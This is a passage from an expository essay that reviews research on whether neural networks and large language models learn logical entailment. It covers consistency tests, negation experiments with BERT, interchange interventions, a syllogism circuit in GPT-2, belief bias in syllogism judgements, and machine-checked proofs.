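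Consistency alone does not prove understanding. A system that answered "entailment" to every pair would break none of the five rules, yet it would get two thirds of SNLI wrong. Four of the rules either apply only when the system answers "contradiction" or "neutral", or require more entailments. Consistency is informative only in a system that is also accurate, and a system trained directly on the rules may have learned them only for the kinds of sentences in its training data.

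### Splitting hypotheses into smaller claims

For LLMs, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, devised a more demanding test. They took 1,000 pairs from SNLI's test set and had an LLM split each hypothesis into "atoms", short statements that each contain one piece of information. In one pair, the premise is that a father and his daughter are riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is that two men cut grass by hand. The atoms include "There are two people", which the premise entails, and "There are two people who are men", which it contradicts. (The researchers also count "There are people cutting grass" as entailed, although nobody has to cut grass while riding down a street.)

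Six LLMs labelled the full pairs, with 12 solved examples in the prompt. Each LLM then decided which atoms followed from the hypothesis, and labelled the premise against those atoms only. Its answers counted as consistent if they met these conditions:

- If it had answered that the premise entails the hypothesis, the premise must entail every atom.
- If it had answered "contradiction", the premise must contradict at least one atom.
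- If it had answered "neutral", at least one atom must be neutral and none may be a contradiction.

| LLM | Accuracy on full pairs (%) | Consistent, all pairs (%) | Consistent, correctly labelled pairs (%) | Consistent, predicted entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 76.0 |
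| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 70.4 |

Even when an LLM labelled the full pair correctly, its answers about the parts were inconsistent with that label in 10% to 20% of cases. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate of the six LLMs, but GPT-4o was more consistent. All six were less consistent on pairs they had labelled wrongly, so inconsistency is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong.

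Some of the failures may not be failures of logic, because the condition for contradictions is too strict. "Exactly one of Ann and Bob is singing" contradicts "Ann and Bob are singing", but it is neutral towards "Ann is singing" and towards "Bob is singing". The condition for neutral pairs also assumes that the atoms together contain everything in the hypothesis.

The condition for entailments has neither problem, since it is transitivity. If the premise entails the hypothesis and the hypothesis entails the atom, the premise must entail the atom. The LLMs still broke this condition for 11% to 30% of the entailments they predicted. One wrong answer makes the whole example inconsistent, so the error rate for individual atoms is lower, at about 2% to 7% if a hypothesis has five atoms and the errors are independent. That is low for judging pairs, but a person who understood transitivity and saw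 the three statements side by side would hardly ever make this mistake. The LLMs were given each question in a separate prompt, so the test measures how consistent their separate judgements are, not whether they could apply transitivity if asked to.

### Does a statement entail itself?

Some LLMs occasionally failed to recognise that a statement entails itself, which is the simplest rule of entailment. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that one LLM got one of 180 such pairs of mathematical statements wrong, and that a larger run had three errors in 2,312 pairs, or 0.13%.

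Given "We do not include any guiding examples" as both premise and hypothesis, the LLM wrote that the two were identical and conveyed the same information. It then concluded that there was "no logical inference or contradiction between them" and chose "neutral". The prompt had asked it to answer as a logician, and in logic every sentence entails itself. The answer is less strange in ordinary speech, where nobody calls repeating a sentence an inference. The LLM's explanation therefore shows faulty reasoning about entailment, even though it nearly always judged such pairs correctly.

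The same researchers had GPT-4 write hypotheses for mathematical premises and later label them. Of the hypotheses it had written as neutral, it labelled 41% as entailments. Some of these changes were presumably corrections, since the mathematicians on the team agreed with only 83% of the intended labels.

All these LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and their rare mistakes about identical sentences are a poor guide to current models. Another of their mistakes shows a more serious difficulty. The premise was that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group, a type of algebraic structure, and the hypothesis was that monopoles form one. None of the first five LLMs gave the mathematicians' answer, "neutral". Whether a sentence entails the version with a more general term depends on the rest of the sentence. "She found a magnetic monopole" entails that she found a monopole, but a claim about all magnetic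 monopoles does not entail the same claim about all monopoles.

### "Not moving" and "not dancing"

Negation is the clearest case. Everyone who is dancing is moving, so "She is dancing" entails "She is moving". Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. "She is not moving" entails "She is not dancing", but a person who isn't dancing may well be moving.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tests whether networks learn this reversal. The researchers replaced one noun in sentences from SNLI with a more general or more specific one. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the same pair in the opposite order is neutral. They made 2,678 pairs, 1,202 of them with "not", and used only nouns that appear in SNLI's training data.

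A BERT model trained on SNLI correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. It had evidently learned that flowers are plants, but it answered as though "not" weren't there. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so BERT had little data from which to learn that negation reverses the direction of entailment. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the results, perhaps because few of them depend on this reversal.

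The researchers then trained the networks further on some of the pairs with "not" and tested them on others with different nouns. A network that had only memorised the pairing of "not plants" with "not flowers" would fail this test. BERT scored 90.0% on the new pairs, and its accuracy on SNLI stayed at 90.5%.

That is a good result, but it is weak evidence that BERT had learned how negation works. Every pair in this last test contains "not", so a network could pass by always reversing its old answers. A very simple network that averages the words of each sentence, and so ignores their order, scored 95.5%, although its SNLI accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. BERT's SNLI score stayed stable, so it is unlikely to be reversing every answer. That score doesn't show what BERT does instead, so the researchers examined its internal workings.

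### Swapping internal states

A short procedure solves all 2,678 pairs:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns (from specific to general, or from general to specific) and store it.
2. Check whether the sentences contain "not".
3. If they do, reverse the stored relation. Otherwise, leave it alone.
4. Answer "entailment" if the result is from specific to general, and "neutral" if it isn't.

If BERT follows this procedure, some part of the network must store the relation between the nouns, and later parts must use it. The researchers first trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the relation from BERT's internal vectors, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each of its 12 layers. The probes succeeded at almost every location tested. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

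To test for use, the researchers swapped vectors between inputs. Their illustration works like this:

1. BERT processes "a pug runs" and "a dog runs", and the researchers copy the vector at one location. If the hypothesis is right, it records "from specific to general".
2. BERT then processes a pair that goes from "not a tree" to "not an elm". The nouns go from general to specific, "not" reverses this, and the answer is "entailment".
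3. The researchers run the second pair again, but put the copied vector in place of the original.
4. The stored relation should now be "from specific to general". "Not" reverses it, so the answer should change to "neutral".

If the nouns are related in the same way in both inputs, the swap should change nothing. The researchers tried 36 locations on a sample and chose the most promising one, the replaced noun in the hypothesis at the third layer. They made about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples.

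They found a group of 98 examples within which every swap had the effect the procedure predicts, and smaller groups of 63, 47 and 37. If swaps changed the answers at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. So BERT's internal states do behave like the stored relation, at least for some examples.

The qualification "in places" matters because the largest group is under 4% of the dataset, and its examples contain only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. BERT may have stored the relation in the same way for one family of related words rather than for nouns in general. But the standard was strict, since a single wrong swap excludes an example from a group. The search also covered only one location in full, and BERT could store the relation in different places for different inputs. The word "partially" in the paper's title is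 therefore fair. We could not have learned even this much about how BERT reached its answers from an accuracy of 90% alone.

Lee and colleagues warn of general weaknesses in such experiments. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change may work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. A match between a network and a procedure is good evidence that the procedure describes the network on the inputs tested, but another procedure might fit equally well.

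### A circuit for syllogisms

Later work has looked for mechanisms in language models not trained on NLI data. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the unfinished syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to C and B as the next letter.

The researchers found a group of attention heads that together produce the answer C. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Early heads push the model towards B, because "All A are" was followed by B the first time. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice. One head then lowers the probability of B, and later heads carry C to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled this circuit, performance dropped. When they disabled every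 other head instead, performance recovered fully. The circuit worked just as well when they replaced letters with numbers or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

This mechanism is real and doesn't depend on the subject matter, but it has less to do with entailment than it appears to. The first premise is "All A are B", so "Therefore, all A are B" also follows. The circuit moves the model from this trivial conclusion to the equally valid one that people expect of a syllogism. The task also never includes premises from which nothing new follows, which is where older LLMs did worst. Kim and colleagues note that the mechanism, a kind of error correction, differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

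The circuit also doesn't make GPT-2 good at logic. GPT-2 preferred the expected ending for 67% of syllogisms of this form, when guessing would get 50%. Of the 15 valid forms the researchers tested, the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four on which GPT-2 scored at least 60%. On some other forms, GPT-2 scored below 10%. Several small models from other families showed similar patterns. Two Qwen models were nearly perfect on the version with letters, though their suppression took a slightly different form.

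With real words, the circuit was still enough to restore most of the performance when the premises were true, such as "All men are humans". It was not enough when the premises were false, such as "All people are blond", apparently because other heads that encode world knowledge also influenced the answer.

### Validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied this interference in ten newer LLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The LLMs had to decide whether syllogisms were valid. Half of the 1,280 syllogisms had true conclusions, like "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, like "Some dogs are cats". The researchers measured how far belief influenced the answers with a "content effect":

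content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, true − accuracy on valid, false) + (accuracy on invalid, false − accuracy on invalid, true)],

where "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. The effect is 0 if belief makes no difference and 1 if belief alone decides the answer. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 0, so a preference for one answer cannot pass for belief bias here.

| LLM and method | Valid, true (%) | Valid, false (%) | Invalid, true (%) | Invalid, false (%) | Content effect |
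|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering directly | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95.3 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 0.01 |

To find the cause, the researchers recorded each LLM's internal state just before its answer. They averaged the states that preceded "valid", subtracted the average of those that preceded "invalid", and called the difference the model's validity direction. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way, using a separate task in which the LLM judged whether single statements were true. In the later layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed nearly all the model's answers about validity.

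The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two Qwen models. The similarity between validity and two control directions, one for harmlessness and one for whether a word is more general than another, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction also changed answers about validity. Across the models, greater similarity between validity and plausibility was associated with a larger content effect. An adjustment that made the two directions less similar reduced the effect and improved accuracy.

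This is evidence both for and against premise 4. The LLMs have an internal state that controls their verdicts on validity, which memorised pairs alone would not require. But that state does not fully separate validity from the truth of the conclusion, and separating them is nearly the whole point of the concept of validity. Some of the similarity between the two in the LLMs may come from the wording of the answers, because "valid" and "true" both express approval. The control tasks make this less likely but do not rule it out.

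The similarity remained above 0.5 even when the LLMs wrote out their reasoning, although Qwen3's bias then almost vanished. So the overlap doesn't always lead to biased answers. Presumably the model works out its answer in the written steps, before the point at which the researchers recorded its state. A model can confuse a concept when answering quickly and still be able to use it when reasoning slowly, as people often do.

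### Entailment in sentence probabilities

One could also look for entailment in what LLMs learn during pretraining. Lee and colleagues' claim that predicting the next word well depends on implicitly modelling entailment goes back to a theory about how people talk. People rarely say "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence adds nothing. If speakers always avoid such redundancy, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation, and one could tell from a perfect language model's probabilities which sentences entail which.

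Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested this on real LLMs, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. For a premise x and a hypothesis y, the theory gives the score

E(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end),

where p(x, y) is the probability of a text consisting of x and then y, and "end" means that the text stops. The first two terms measure how readily y follows x, compared with stopping. The last two subtract the same quantity for y following itself. If x entails y, saying y after x is as redundant as saying y twice, so the score should be about zero. For other pairs it should be higher.

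The score separated entailments from other pairs on RTE, MNLI, ANLI and another broad dataset, well above chance though far from perfectly. But it worked in the opposite direction, with higher scores for entailments. The result was similar when the researchers left contradictions out, so it was not just because contradictions are unlikely continuations. LLMs that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. The original direction worked best on a set of artificial sentences with "and" and "or".

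Merrill and colleagues suggest that people don't avoid redundancy as much as the theory assumes. They searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them, and found that these made up between 0.2% and 1.9% of the total. Under the theory, the share should be at most about one in 22,000. People repeat themselves to summarise or explain, so an entailed sentence can be a natural thing to say next.

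Word overlap, which led to BERT's errors on HANS, may also explain some of the score's success. LLMs give higher probabilities to words that have just appeared, and entailed hypotheses in MNLI tend to share words with their premises. The experiment's baseline controls for sentence length but not for shared words. The experiment is good evidence that the probabilities contain information about entailment, but much weaker evidence that the LLMs represent the relation itself.

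### Machine-checked proofs

The best evidence that some AI systems can follow the rules of entailment now comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems and wrote some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A proof of this kind avoids most of the problems with NLI scores. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so no annotator has to judge it. A model relying on cues that are right 90% of the time can get an excellent score on SNLI, but at that rate its chance of getting 100 independent steps right is about three in 100,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a system can try again after Lean rejects a step. But it still has to find steps that lead to the theorem, and trial and error alone would not get through a long proof.

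Writing a proof also requires some reasoning about entailment. To prove a claim by contradiction, a mathematician or an AI assumes its opposite and must keep track of what depends on that assumption while deriving the contradiction. But if a mathematician guided the AI, the finished proof isn't evidence of what the AI can do alone.

None of this evidence depends on NLI benchmarks, and it doesn't make a fine-tuned BERT's 90% accuracy stronger evidence that the model has learned entailment. It also concerns strict entailment between formal statements, whose meaning Lean fixes exactly. A system that can write long proofs in Lean could still disagree with SNLI's annotators about whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music.
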